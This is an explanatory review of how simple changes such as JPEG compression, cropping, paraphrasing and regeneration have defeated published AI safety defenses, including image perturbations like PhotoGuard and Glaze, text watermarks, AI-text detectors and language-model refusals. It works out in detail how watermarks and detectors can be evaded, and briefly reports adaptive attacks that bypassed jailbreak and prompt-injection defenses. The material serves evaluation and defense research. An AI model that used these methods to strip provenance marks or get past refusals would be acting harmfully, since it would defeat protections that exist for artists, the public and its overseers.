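# How Often Simple Input Transformations Have Broken Published AI Safety Defenses

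## What counts as a simple transformation, a defense and a break

Technical defenses against the misuse of AI include adding faint noise to a photograph to stop image generators from editing it, hiding a mark in AI-made text, detecting machine-written essays, and making chatbots refuse dangerous requests. A simple transformation is an ordinary change that requires no knowledge of the defense and preserves the content's meaning or appearance, such as compressing a photograph as a JPEG, cropping it, or rewording or translating a paragraph. Researchers in computer security and machine learning have repeatedly found that such changes undo defenses that were published as effective.

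Simple transformations have broken published defenses often enough to matter, but very unevenly. *PREEMPT* (2026), a test of image protections under editing, found that JPEG compression, blur and brightness changes did little harm to the protections, while cropping with resizing did the most. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026) found that JPEG compression and resizing to half size generally improved the AI edits that the protections were meant to spoil, though some schemes held up better than others. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 removal methods against 32 hidden image watermarks. Many recent watermarks tolerated moderate JPEG compression, but rotating the image or rebuilding it with a generative model did far more damage. A single percentage can't summarize these results, partly because researchers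 define "simple" and "broken" differently.

### Four families of defense

A protective perturbation is faint noise added to an image. Its developers promise the image's owner, often an artist or the person shown, that the noise will keep AI models from editing the image, learning from it or recognizing the face. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write this promise as two conditions in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*. The owner publishes x′ in place of the original x. First, the difference d(x, x′) must stay below a small limit ε, so that people still see the same picture. Second, F(g(x′)) must differ from y, where F is the unwanted AI system, y is the output its operator wants, and g is whatever anyone does to the picture after release. Simple transformations are possible choices of g, so a developer who tests only the untouched file has tested only the case where g changes nothing.

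A watermark is a hidden signal in AI-made content. The AI provider promises the public, and increasingly regulators, that a detector can identify the content later. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version for text. When several words would work equally well, a secret key and the preceding words determine which one is used, and whoever holds the key can later check for the pattern. Anthropic expects some of the mark to survive light editing but not a rewrite of every word. According to the European Commission, EU transparency duties that apply from 2 August 2026 require marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, and about 190 organizations had signed the accompanying code of practice by the end of July. The law firm PLMJ says a marking must maintain its performance under conditions that include screenshots,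 resizing, rotation and translation.

An AI-content detector is meant to identify AI-generated content from the content alone, without any planted signal. For text, that means using habits of phrasing or the statistics of word choice. Vendors promise this ability to teachers, moderators and employers.

To prevent harmful use of a language model, developers train it to refuse dangerous requests or use a separate guard model to screen its inputs and outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes defenses against jailbreaks from defenses against prompt injection. Jailbreak defenses are meant to protect the public from users who try to extract harmful material. Prompt injection defenses are meant to protect the user from outsiders who try to hijack the model while it works on the user's behalf.

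### Transformations by effort

| Class | What happens | Knowledge of the defense | Simple? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental processing | A platform re-encodes an upload; a reader takes a screenshot | None, and no intent to defeat anything | Yes |
| Deliberate off-the-shelf operation | Someone compresses, resizes, rewords or translates to get past a defense | None, beyond a suspicion that one exists | Yes |
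| Regeneration | Someone passes content through a ready-made generative model that rebuilds it | None | Borderline; needs its own tally |
| Adaptive attack | Someone designs or tunes an attack against one defense | Partial or full | No |

Failure under incidental processing is the hardest to excuse, because it happens without an attacker. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) points out that Instagram, Facebook, X and WhatsApp all compress pictures before anyone else can obtain them. For text, Shill and Nandi (2026) note in *Attacking Only Half the Data* that people routinely run their own writing through grammar correction and formatting, and that invisible characters also get into it.

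The same operation can be a deliberate attack or a benign step, depending on why someone performs it. In *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing*, Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein (2023) deliberately compressed pictures protected by PhotoGuard, which adds noise to prevent AI editing, and could then edit them. But saving a screenshot as a JPEG also compresses the picture, and they concede that re-encoding could pass for a benign step. Blurring, rotating and flipping the same pictures did not restore normal editing, so a defense can fail against one simple transformation and still withstand similar ones.

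Regeneration is a borderline case. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, used five ready-made image models, with a short text instruction and no knowledge of the schemes, to remove protections in eight case studies. That meets the first half of the definition. The second half, keeping the appearance, holds only within limits, because a stronger setting destroys more of the protection but may also change a face. They also reported the best of eight instructions for each case, which is a mild form of tuning. More capable models removed protections better, so findings on regeneration go out of date sooner than findings on JPEG. Adding these results to those for compression and resizing would inflate the count for ordinary operations.

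Some papers use methods from more than one category. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes its methods against the art-protection tools Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth as ranging upward from low effort. Adding random noise is an off-the-shelf operation, but the paper's most effective preprocessing step is regeneration, because it enlarges the picture with a generative model. The line is even less clear for text, since machine paraphrase and machine translation also use generative models. It seems fairest to count both as off-the-shelf operations, because a person could do the same by hand. A paraphraser trained specifically to evade detectors, however, belongs with adaptive attacks.

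*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adaptive adversaries as ones that adapt to the specific details of a defense, and holds that testing against anything weaker is of very limited use. Nasr and colleagues showed why when they bypassed 12 language-model defenses, most with attack success rates above 90%. The original papers had mostly reported rates near zero, often on static test sets of known attacks. These results are strong evidence against the defenses but no evidence about simple transformations, so a count that included them would not measure how often simple transformations break defenses. A defense that fails under compression will also fail against an expert, who can compress too, but the reverse does not follow.

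### Who moves last

In any single encounter, the attacker sees the defense before acting. The families differ in whether the defender can respond afterward.

The owner of a classifier can update it after a break. When Shill and Nandi put invisible characters into human-written text, one detector flagged 98.5% of it as AI-made. Stripping the characters before scoring brought the figure back to 1%. Any vendor could ship that fix the same week. Guard models can be updated in the same way, but nobody can take back a harmful answer that a model has already given.

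People who publish a perturbed picture cannot change the copies that others have already saved. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) showed why this matters in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, which examines Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that perturb photographs so that recognition models trained on them misidentify the person. A company can scrape the pictures, keep them, and choose its training method later. It doesn't need to study the tool, because it can wait for a recognition model that the perturbation doesn't fool. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and was ineffective against MagFace, a recognition model from March 2021. Switching to a better perturbation later doesn't help the user, because the company can train on the old pictures alone, and faces change slowly enough for those pictures to remain useful for years.

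Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call this a flipped version of the usual contest. Noise meant to fool a classifier is normally added last, which is an advantage, whereas protective noise has to withstand whatever is done to the image afterward. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) adds that the owner can neither see nor restrict the tools that others later apply. Updates help only with future uploads. After Hönig and colleagues disclosed their results, Glaze's developers released version 2.1 to counter those specific attacks, but it can't protect pictures that people had already downloaded.

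Watermarks fall between perturbations and classifiers. A provider can improve its detector later, but it cannot strengthen the signal in a text or image that has left its servers. A successful test of a perturbation or watermark on publication day therefore shows only that it held against the tools available then. For a classifier, a success or failure applies only to the version tested.

### The metrics, worked through

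Suppose a detector scores 1,000 human and 1,000 AI texts, and flags every text above some threshold as AI-made. If 10 human texts score above it, the false-positive rate (FPR) is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. If 740 AI texts do, the true-positive rate (TPR) at 1% FPR is 74%. Shill and Nandi measured these rates for Binoculars, a detector that compares two language models' readings of a text. The counts here are scaled to round numbers.

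When a program paraphrases the 1,000 AI texts and the threshold stays the same, Binoculars catches 680 of them. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the defense fails, is therefore 32%. But Binoculars had already missed 260 of the original texts, so paraphrasing lowered its detection rate by six percentage points. Reporting the attack success rate without the 26% miss rate on the original texts makes the effect of paraphrasing look much larger.

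AUROC, the remaining common measure, does not use a threshold. Pairing each AI text with each human text gives a million pairs, and AUROC is the fraction in which the AI text has the higher score. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Binoculars ranked 854,000 pairs correctly before the paraphrase, an AUROC of 0.854, and 935,000 after it, an AUROC of 0.935. Its AUROC rose even though it caught fewer AI texts. The paraphrase lifted many low-scoring AI texts above human ones and pushed some high-scoring ones below the threshold, and AUROC weighs every pair equally. A teacher who will tolerate one false accusation in a hundred cares only about performance at the threshold that gives that rate, so TPR at a fixed FPR is the better measure for claims about use.

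A transformation can also change the false positive rate (FPR). When invisible characters were added to both human and AI text, a simple detector based on word probabilities flagged about 980 in 1,000 human texts as AI-written, up from 10. The usual test compares altered AI text with unaltered human text, and on that test the detector's AUROC rose from 0.752 to 0.996. When both kinds of text were altered, its AUROC was 0.576. A defense can therefore fail by flagging human text, and the usual test can show this failure as an improvement.

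Watermark studies often demand a much lower FPR. Abud and colleagues use 0.01%, or one false alarm in 10,000, which is too low to measure with a sample of 1,000. They instead calculate the threshold by assuming that the message bits read from an unmarked image behave like fair coin tosses. For a message of k bits, the threshold is the smallest number of matching bits that k tosses would reach with probability 0.0001 or less. For 32 bits, that is 27 matches. The calculated FPR is accurate only if the coin-toss assumption holds.

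When a protection is tested against several attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting per example, so that an image counts as lost if any of the attacks works on it. Suppose compression, resizing and cropping each defeat a protection on 30 images out of 100. The owner loses 30 images if all three defeat the same ones and 90 if there is no overlap, although the average for each attack is 30% in both cases.

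### Weakened or broken

*PrivMark* (2026) shows why the distinction between weakening a defense and breaking it matters. The method perturbs a photograph so that a model that reads images will refuse to reveal private details from it. LLaVA-1.5, an open model of that type, refused 2.8% of the time on unprotected pictures and 72.7% on protected ones. Mild JPEG compression (quality 90) cut the refusal rate on protected pictures to 44.8%, and heavy compression (quality 50) cut it to 23.7%. Mild compression therefore weakened the protection without removing it. Heavy compression eliminated two thirds of the refusals, but the rate was still about eight times that for unprotected pictures. Whether this counts as a break depends on a threshold that evaluators have to state, preferably before running the test.

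What counts as a break also depends on the point of comparison, which partly explains why the two image studies discussed at the start seem to conflict. *PREEMPT* compares transformed protected pictures with unprotected ones, finds that a difference remains, and concludes that the protections are largely robust. The portrait study compares protected pictures before and after the transformation, finds that the AI edits get better, and concludes that protection degrades. Both conclusions can be true of the same scheme. A convincing report of a break gives results without protection, with protection, and with protection after the transformation. The third result should be close to the first.

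A break also has to contradict something the inventors claimed. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside a defense's stated assumptions can be useful research but "is not a break of the defense". Applied strictly, that rule would mean that JPEG compression could never break a defense whose developer hadn't mentioned it. But a developer who offers a tool for pictures on social media can reasonably be taken to imply that it withstands what those sites do to pictures. PhotoGuard is hard to classify because its inventors had warned that transformations might reduce its effect. The evidence against it is also a set of example edits with no success rate, which shows a weakness but not how large it is.

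Finally, the content must stay usable to the person who wants to misuse it. *PrivMark* classes quality-50 compression as an attack because it visibly spoils the picture the uploader wanted to share. That is a fair reason not to call the compression incidental, but not to discount the result, because someone looking for a home address doesn't care if the image is blocky. Image quality does matter to an art forger, so Hönig and colleagues had people compare forgeries made from protected and unprotected art for both quality and style.

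A defense can also look stronger than it is when nobody checks whether the transformed input is still usable. The original tests of Glaze used only very heavy JPEG compression, at quality levels between 10 and 20. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argue that such damage could by itself make a style look uncopied, and that levels between 65 and 95 would have been more informative. By contrast, Pleimling and colleagues destroyed VINE, a 2025 image watermark, by cropping away 0.7% of the picture, which left the image clearly usable. For text, Shill and Nandi measured how closely the meaning of an altered document matched the source. Swapping about a fifth of the words for synonyms scored 0.92, and paraphrasing scored 0.87. For refusals, the model's answer must stay usable. If a translated request gets a garbled or harmless reply, it has got past the refusal without obtaining what the refusal was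 meant to withhold.

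## Case reports: single defenses retested after publication

Evidence against a published defense often begins with a case report, a kind of study that predates generative AI. Someone takes one defense, or a few competing products, applies a transformation the inventors had not tested, and publishes the results.

### StirMark and the copyright marks of the 1990s

During the 1990s, companies and university groups developed software that hid copyright marks in pictures and sound recordings. A mark could hold a serial number to trace whoever had leaked a copy, or a copyright message to prove ownership. Kuhn (1997) released *StirMark*, a free program for testing such marks. It imitates printing a picture on a high-quality printer and scanning it again. It stretches, shears, shifts and rotates the picture by random amounts too small to notice, recalculates the pixels, and adds a slight error to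 the colors. By default, a corner moves inward by no more than 2% of the picture's shorter side, and the color error is at most 1.5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1998), in *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems*, explain that many serious schemes survived rotation, resizing or lossy compression alone, but not in combination. In response they created StirMark, which also bends the whole picture slightly and finishes with medium JPEG compression. Their paper lists seven schemes as broken or seriously limited, but the amount of evidence varies widely from scheme to scheme.

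| Scheme | What defeated it | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|
| NEC's method | StirMark | On one photograph, the detection score fell from 21.08 to 3.74, well below the threshold |
| PictureMarc | StirMark; also cutting the picture into tiles that a web page reassembles | A statement that StirMark removes the marks; one tiled example |
| SysCoP | Deleting some columns of pixels and duplicating others; also StirMark | One picture in which SysCoP's own detector no longer found the mark |
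| SureSign and JK PGS | StirMark, especially with JPEG compression afterward | Kuhn's remark that this works "more or less reliably" |
| EIKONAmark | Not specified | Its place on the list |
| Echo hiding (sound) | A purpose-built echo remover | Graphs of how accurately the program estimates the echo |

PictureMarc mattered most commercially because it came with Adobe Photoshop and Corel Draw. The result for NEC's method is the best documented, and the attackers used the settings its inventors had suggested, but it comes from one photograph of a Cambridge chapel. Kuhn had advised users to repeat each test with different random distortions, for example 100, to estimate the probability that StirMark breaks a mark. Petitcolas and colleagues published no such estimates, but they proposed treating any image mark that fails StirMark as "unacceptably easy to break", and they held that this ruled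 out most commercial schemes.

The basic form of StirMark fits the definition of a simple transformation because it requires no knowledge of the watermark and imitates printing and scanning, which people do anyway. The version with bending is closer to an attack designed against a whole family of products, because its authors had seen what those products could withstand.

Echo hiding stores each bit as an echo too short to hear. Unlike simpler sound marks, it survived when attackers deleted or duplicated about one sound sample in 500. They then tried a standard filtering technique, which was "not very successful", and removing an echo of guessed strength, which also failed. They succeeded only with a program that repeatedly estimated the echo and subtracted it. Echo hiding therefore belongs among the defenses that withstood the simple transformation but not an expert's adaptive attack.

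The 1998 paper argues against the idea of one mark for every purpose. The recording industry had asked for a sound mark that would carry 20 bits per second and survive a long list of processing steps, and Petitcolas and colleagues expected any system that attempted all of this to fail. They thought practical schemes were probably feasible for most narrower uses, such as monitoring radio broadcasts, where a mark has to survive only natural interference. In a follow-up, *Evaluation of copyright marking systems* (1999), Petitcolas and Anderson proposed a shared benchmark of attacks "that any system ought to survive", so that buyers could compare products.

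### PhotoGuard and JPEG compression

PhotoGuard, a defense against AI image editing, had the same problem. In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) designed it to work against Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator. To edit a picture, the generator's encoder compresses it into a numerical code, a denoising network changes the code step by step to match a text request, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture.

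There are two versions of the protection. The encoder version chooses the noise δ for a picture x so as to

minimize ‖E(x + δ) − z‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here E is the encoder and z is the code of an unrelated target, such as a plain gray picture. The condition means no color value of any pixel may change by more than ε. If the search succeeds, a person still sees the original photograph, but the encoder produces a code close to z. The edit then comes out unrealistic, although it may still follow the text request.

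The diffusion version applies the same limit to the noise but targets the whole editing process f:

minimize ‖f(x + δ) − t‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where t is the picture that the editor should produce instead, such as plain gray. This disrupts the influence of the text request as well. It also takes far more memory, so Salman and colleagues calculated their adjustments through only a few of the denoising steps.

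PhotoGuard's inventors set ε, the most the noise could change a color value, to 16/255 of the value's range, or about 6%, and tested 60 edits. They compared each edit of a protected picture with the same edit of the unprotected one. On structural similarity, where 1 means identical, random noise of equal strength scored 0.75, PhotoGuard's encoder version 0.58 and its diffusion version 0.50. Both versions therefore disrupted editing more than random noise did, but the tests used only unaltered protected files. In discussing limitations, the inventors warned that cropping, filters, rotation "or other means" might remove the effect, and suggested that existing research on sturdier perturbations could fix this.

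Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran the retest with PhotoGuard's own public code. Their first example was an edit to put a dog in heavy rain. With the encoder version of the defense, the dog's paw blended into something like foam. After JPEG compression at quality 65, the edit looked much like one made from the unprotected photograph, and the rain was more prominent. The encoder version's protection faded between quality 95 and 85, and the diffusion version's between 85 and 75, which are mild settings that leave a photograph usable.

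The difference between the two ranges is weak evidence that the diffusion version is sturdier. Each range comes from compressing a single picture, and the two versions were tested with different pictures and different requests, so the diffusion version's picture may just have been harder to edit. The strength of the encoder version's noise is also uncertain, because the retest gives its limit as 0.1 without stating the scale. If color values run from 0 to 1, that is roughly 25/255, which is stronger than the original; if they run from −1 to 1, it is roughly 13/255, which is weaker.

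Of the other transformations in the retest, rotations, flips and Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbors, failed outright. Stronger Gaussian blur also destroyed the subject. Median blur replaces each pixel with the middle value of its surroundings. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call it ineffective, but at larger settings the edits seemed to start keeping the original subject.

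PhotoGuard's inventors listed rotation and filters as threats to its protection. Rotation and Gaussian blur left the protection working, but JPEG compression, which was not on the list, removed it. The inventors had admitted that some transformation might defeat PhotoGuard, but they also wrote that people could "continue to share their (immunized) images as usual". That promise was too broad, because for many people sharing as usual includes JPEG compression.

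Sandoval-Segura and colleagues went further and judged imperceptible perturbations of any kind inadequate, so far, for high-stakes use. They argue that some procedure for recovering a protected picture's meaning must exist, because people can still recognize the picture. They are right, but the procedure may be impractical or unavailable to a would-be forger. They also accept that a developer could include JPEG compression in the two objectives and obtain noise that resists it, but they question how many times a protector would want to adapt the noise this way.

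Both sides could run Stable Diffusion 1.5 on their own machines, and PhotoGuard needed that access to compute its noise. According to *MIRAGE* (2026), most of the powerful image editors are now available only through a company's interface. The 2023 result therefore can't show whether JPEG compression matters for protections aimed at those editors, or whether PhotoGuard would disturb them at all.

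### Glaze's own compression test

The dispute over Glaze is about a robustness test that its inventors did run. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for artists whose style others copy by training an image generator on their work. The tool adds noise that moves a picture toward a different style in the generator's internal representation, so that a model trained on several such pictures learns the wrong style. Working artists looked at four original pieces and four imitations, and the main measure, the protection success rate, is the share who rated the protection successful or very successful. With Stable Diffusion, the rate was about 5% without Glaze and at least 93% with it.

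Glaze's inventors then tested it against a copyist who used countermeasures. When the copyist added random noise to the protected art or compressed it as JPEG before training, Glaze's success rate stayed above 87.4%. When the copyist also cleaned up the imitations with a denoising or upscaling program, it stayed above 85.3%. Reviewers had no obvious reason to object, and the paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at the 2023 USENIX Security Symposium, according to Glaze's publications page.

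Shan and colleagues tested Glaze against JPEG compression only at the very low quality levels, between 10 and 20, that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues criticized as too damaging. Shan and colleagues report that artists counted the protection as successful when an imitation was of poor quality. This rule is defensible, because a copyist wants imitations good enough to pass for the artist's work, but it means a high score can come from the compression damage instead of from Glaze.

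In the same paper, Shan and colleagues also tested a weaker image generator, whose pictures were generally worse. Without Glaze, artists still rated the "protection" successful about 30% of the time, compared with about 5% for Stable Diffusion. Poor quality alone therefore raised the rate by about 25 percentage points. That is too little to explain a rate of 87%, but compression at quality 10 may do more harm than a mediocre generator. Training on unprotected art compressed to the same level, and showing those imitations to the same artists, would separate the effect of poor quality from that of Glaze. Shan and colleagues describe no such control in their account of the test.

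A copyist can also choose the compression level, and would choose one that leaves the art looking good, but the published test covers levels that a sensible copyist would avoid. It doesn't show how well Glaze holds up at quality 85, where the protection from PhotoGuard's encoder version had already weakened. PhotoGuard's result can't answer that question, because Glaze has to influence a model during training, while PhotoGuard only has to spoil a single edit.

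The Glaze team claims more on its website than it tested in its paper. The website lists screenshots, cropping, resizing, compression, smoothing and added noise, and states that "None of those things break Glaze". The team explains that Glaze is not a hidden message and is not brittle, and that an attacker would have to find the particular direction in which each picture has changed. The paper's tests support the claim only for noise, heavy compression and smoothing. On the same web page, the team calls Glaze "not a permanent solution" and warns that a future algorithm could expose art that is protected today. A test of simple transformations addresses only the team's claim about everyday processing.

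The two attacks acknowledged on the website are both more elaborate than JPEG compression. One is IMPRESS, a purification method that Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) reran with the original code, reporting several limitations in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*. The other is the regeneration method of Hönig and colleagues. The Glaze team conceded that this method has a significant effect on version 1.1 and some effect on version 2.0, but objected that it damages faces and textured art. The team also disputed the view, which it attributes to Hönig and colleagues, that imperfect protection is worse than none, arguing that spam filters and virus scanners are useful without being perfect and that artists suffer harm now. This is a fair defense of releasing the tool, but it doesn't support the sentence about screenshots and compression, which artists may rely on when they decide what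 to post.

### From a counterexample to a rate

A claim that protected pictures resist editing covers every picture and every ordinary change to it, so one reproducible counterexample, such as the one in the PhotoGuard retest, shows that the claim was too broad, but not how often the protection fails. If compression defeats the protection on three pictures picked at random, the true failure rate could still be as low as 37%, because at that rate three failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). For ten failures out of ten, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 74%. Both figures assume random selection, but researchers usually select example pictures because they show the effect clearly.

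Case reports are also a selected sample, because researchers tend to retest defenses that are well known, that have public code, or that they already suspect. Some researchers also have their own position in the debate. When Spawning wrote "We seem to have bypassed it" in *We tested Glaze art cloaking*, it was running a different scheme for artists, based on opting out of AI training.

Failed attempts are harder to find, probably because they are hard to interpret. A failure may mean that the defense is strong, or only that the attacker chose a poor setting or wrote poor code. If Petitcolas and colleagues had stopped after their second attempt on echo hiding, the scheme would have looked secure. Similarly, when the Glaze team first tested the method of Hönig and colleagues, it used its own version of the program, which produced worse pictures than the attackers' code did later. A researcher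 who can't rule out these mistakes has little to publish, whereas a single successful edit is enough to show that a defense can be broken.

Some failed attacks were published because they accompanied successful ones. The unsuccessful blurs and rotations appear in the appendix of a paper about successful JPEG compression, and the two failed attempts on echo hiding came before a third that worked. Defenders also have a reason to publish failed attacks, and the Glaze paper describes two outside attempts, one based on repeated smoothing, that did not defeat the tool. An outsider who compressed and cropped protected pictures without result would have neither reason to publish. If most such attempts go unreported, nearly every published retest will describe a success, whatever the true success rate, and adding up case reports will overstate how often simple transformations work.

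## Theory: why harmless changes can remove a protective signal

A protective signal must be too faint for people to notice but strong enough for a program to respond to. Ordinary processing tends to remove faint detail. JPEG compression discards detail that viewers are unlikely to notice, and a person rewording a paragraph can replace any word that doesn't carry the meaning. Some of the resulting damage to the signal can be calculated exactly.

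### Rounding in JPEG

JPEG software splits a picture into a brightness channel and two color channels, then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values. It rewrites the 64 values of a block as 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern, from a flat tone through broad gradients to a fine checkerboard. This step loses almost nothing because it can be reversed. The loss comes when the software divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to the nearest whole number for storage. The viewer's program later multiplies the stored number by the same step size.

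The step sizes come from a table with one entry per pattern, and the quality setting scales these entries up or down. In the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, the smallest entry is 10, for a broad pattern, and the entry for the finest checkerboard is 99. Under the usual scaling rule, the 99 becomes a step of 50 at quality 75 and 10 at quality 95.

Suppose this coefficient is 6 in the original photograph and protective noise raises it to 18. At quality 75, dividing by 50 gives 0.12 and 0.36. Both round to 0, so this part of the protection disappears. At quality 95, dividing by 10 gives 0.6 and 1.8, which round to 1 and 2. The viewer's program restores these to 10 and 20, so most of the original difference of 12 survives.

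Rounding can also enlarge a difference. At quality 75, if the noise raises a coefficient from 20 to 32, it crosses the halfway point at 25. The original value then rounds to 0 and the altered one to 50, so a difference of 12 becomes 50. But in most photographs the fine-pattern coefficients are close to zero, well short of the halfway point, so rounding removes most changes of this size.

PhotoGuard limits its noise to 16 levels out of 255. If the noise shifts every value in a block by the full 16 levels and spreads evenly over the 64 patterns, each coefficient moves by 16. At quality 75, a coefficient near zero in the finest pattern has to reach 25 to survive, so the noise there is lost. It survives in the pattern with a table entry of 10, where the step is only 5. A developer can therefore make noise that resists JPEG by putting it into broad patterns, but the table preserves those patterns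 because people see broad changes more easily, so the noise is also more visible.

This calculation shows how much of the noise remains, but not how an AI editor will respond to it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that Gaussian blur did not undo PhotoGuard's protection, even though it also weakens fine patterns. This may be because blur weakens the noise and the photograph by the same proportion in each pattern, whereas rounding deletes small values and keeps large ones. The researchers suggest that the noise still works after rotations and flips because the editor's encoder treats a rotated or flipped picture much like the original.

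### Counting green words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the green-list watermark. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the watermarking program uses the preceding one to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The program then raises the scores of all green tokens by a fixed amount. As a result, the model usually picks a green word when several would do, but the boost has little effect when only one fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

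The detector doesn't need the language model. It recreates each list from the preceding token, counts the green tokens and computes

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g)),

where G is the number of green tokens, T the length of the text in tokens and g the green share of the vocabulary. Unmarked text should contain about gT green tokens, and z is the excess over that number in standard deviations. With a threshold of 4, the detector wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

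With g = 0.25, a 200-token text would contain 50 green tokens on average by chance. If it contains 100, z is 8.2. If rewording leaves 40% of the signal, or 20 of the 50 extra green tokens, z drops to 3.3 and the detector misses the text. If a 600-token text starts with the same share of green tokens and keeps 40% of the signal, z is 5.7 and the detector still finds the watermark. The longer text scores higher because the excess grows in proportion to length, while the random variation grows only with the square root of length.

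In this example, a text needs 48/r² tokens to reach the threshold, where r is the share of the signal that remains. That is 48 tokens for an untouched text, 300 for one that keeps 40% of its signal, and 4,800 for one that keeps 10%. A student's essay may therefore still be detectable after a light rewording that would hide the origin of a shorter product review.

Replacing 37% of the tokens at random removes about 60% of the signal. Whether a token is green depends on that token and the one before it, so both must stay unchanged to preserve the signal. If 63% of the tokens stay, both members of a pair stay about 40% of the time (0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.40).

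Using a longer run of preceding tokens makes it harder for an attacker to work out the lists, but a single replacement also disturbs more of the tokens that follow. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend runs of two or three tokens for the basic scheme. They also offer a more elaborate version in which one replacement removes only one green token on average.

"A Watermark for Large Language Models" estimates that removing the watermark from a long text requires changing at least about a quarter of the tokens. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, all from green lists that each cover half the vocabulary. An attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens can turn at most 400 red, which leaves a z-score of about 6.3. Without the lists, the same number of changes turns about 200 red and leaves a z-score near 19. This makes it hard to remove the watermark by replacing words one by one, but a full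 paraphrase can easily change more than a quarter of the tokens while keeping the meaning.

The starting margin also varies. In one of their tests, 200-token texts with half the vocabulary green contained 159.5 green tokens on average, against a threshold of about 128. Such a text can lose about half of its excess over the 100 green tokens expected by chance before the detector misses it. Texts that the model had largely memorized, or that followed a fixed template, sometimes fell below the threshold even without edits.

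### A limit on every detector, and how length changes it

A more general result also covers AI-content detectors, which have no planted signal to count. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) starts from the total variation distance V between AI text and human text. V is the largest gap, over all sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text belongs to the set and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

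The texts that a detector flags form one such set, so its TPR can exceed its FPR by at most V. Applying this limit at every threshold and adding up the area under the resulting curve gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + V − V²/2.

If V is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595. Catching 90% of AI texts at a 1% FPR requires a V of at least 0.89, which means the two kinds of text barely overlap.

Sadasivan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to paraphrasing by comparing a machine's rewordings of a passage with people's. If the two are nearly indistinguishable, a watermark detector must either flag many of the people's versions or miss most of the machine's. The mathematics is sound, but how much it matters in practice depends on V, which nobody can measure directly for real language. A paraphraser that copies long phrases from the watermarked original may be easy to tell from a person.

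The prediction that detection will get harder depends on the assumption that better models lower V. To test this, Sadasivan and colleagues merged the vocabulary into five groups and compared text from four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with human web text. The estimated distance fell as the models grew. This is weak evidence because merging words can only hide differences, so the true distance may be much larger than the estimate and need not follow the same trend. Sadasivan and colleagues also acknowledge that V can be close to 1 for watermarked text before anyone alters it, in which case the bound rules out very little.

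Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one sample to judge. Someone investigating a suspected bot account can collect many posts. If the posts are independent, the distance between a collection of AI posts and a collection of human posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collection grows, however small the difference between single posts, as long as it is not zero. Chakraborty and colleagues put the number of samples needed for a target AUROC of A on the order of

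(1/V²) × log(1/(1 − A)).

Halving V quadruples the amount of text required, the same relationship as in the green-list example. Paraphrasing AI text made detection worse, but detection still improved as the text got longer.

Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in one document depend on each other, and that a teacher can't ask a student for a whole series of essays. Chakraborty and colleagues have a version of their result for dependent text, which requires more samples as the dependence grows. The two results are compatible because the upper limit on detection rises with the amount of text the detector receives. The pessimistic reading is more relevant to a single short essay, and the optimistic reading is more relevant to an account with thousands of posts, provided the same model wrote them all.

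### Burying the signal in noise

*Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a form of regeneration removes any image watermark that changes the pixels by a limited amount. The attacker converts the marked image into a numerical representation, adds random noise, and uses a denoising program to rebuild the image. The representation can be the pixels themselves and the denoiser can be a traditional filter, so the proof also covers methods without a generative model.

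Let Δ be the largest total change that the watermark may make to the picture, σ the strength of the added noise, and L the factor by which the representation stretches or shrinks the change. After the attack, telling marked pictures from unmarked ones is at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves whose centers are LΔ/σ standard deviations apart. The denoiser cannot restore information that the noise has hidden. The formula gives the following limits on any possible detector.

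| LΔ/σ | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 9.2% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 75% |

A companion theorem on image quality shows that if the denoiser can restore a noisy picture that never had a watermark, it can restore the watermarked version about as well, with a somewhat higher risk of failure. This guarantee depends on how well the denoiser handles a given amount of noise, which has to be tested by experiment.

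The noise required can be very large because Δ measures the change to the whole picture, while σ applies to each value separately. A color picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. If a watermark changes each value by one level out of 255, Δ is about 887 levels. If noise is added directly to the pixels, a ratio of 1 requires a standard deviation of 887 levels in every value, which would destroy the picture.

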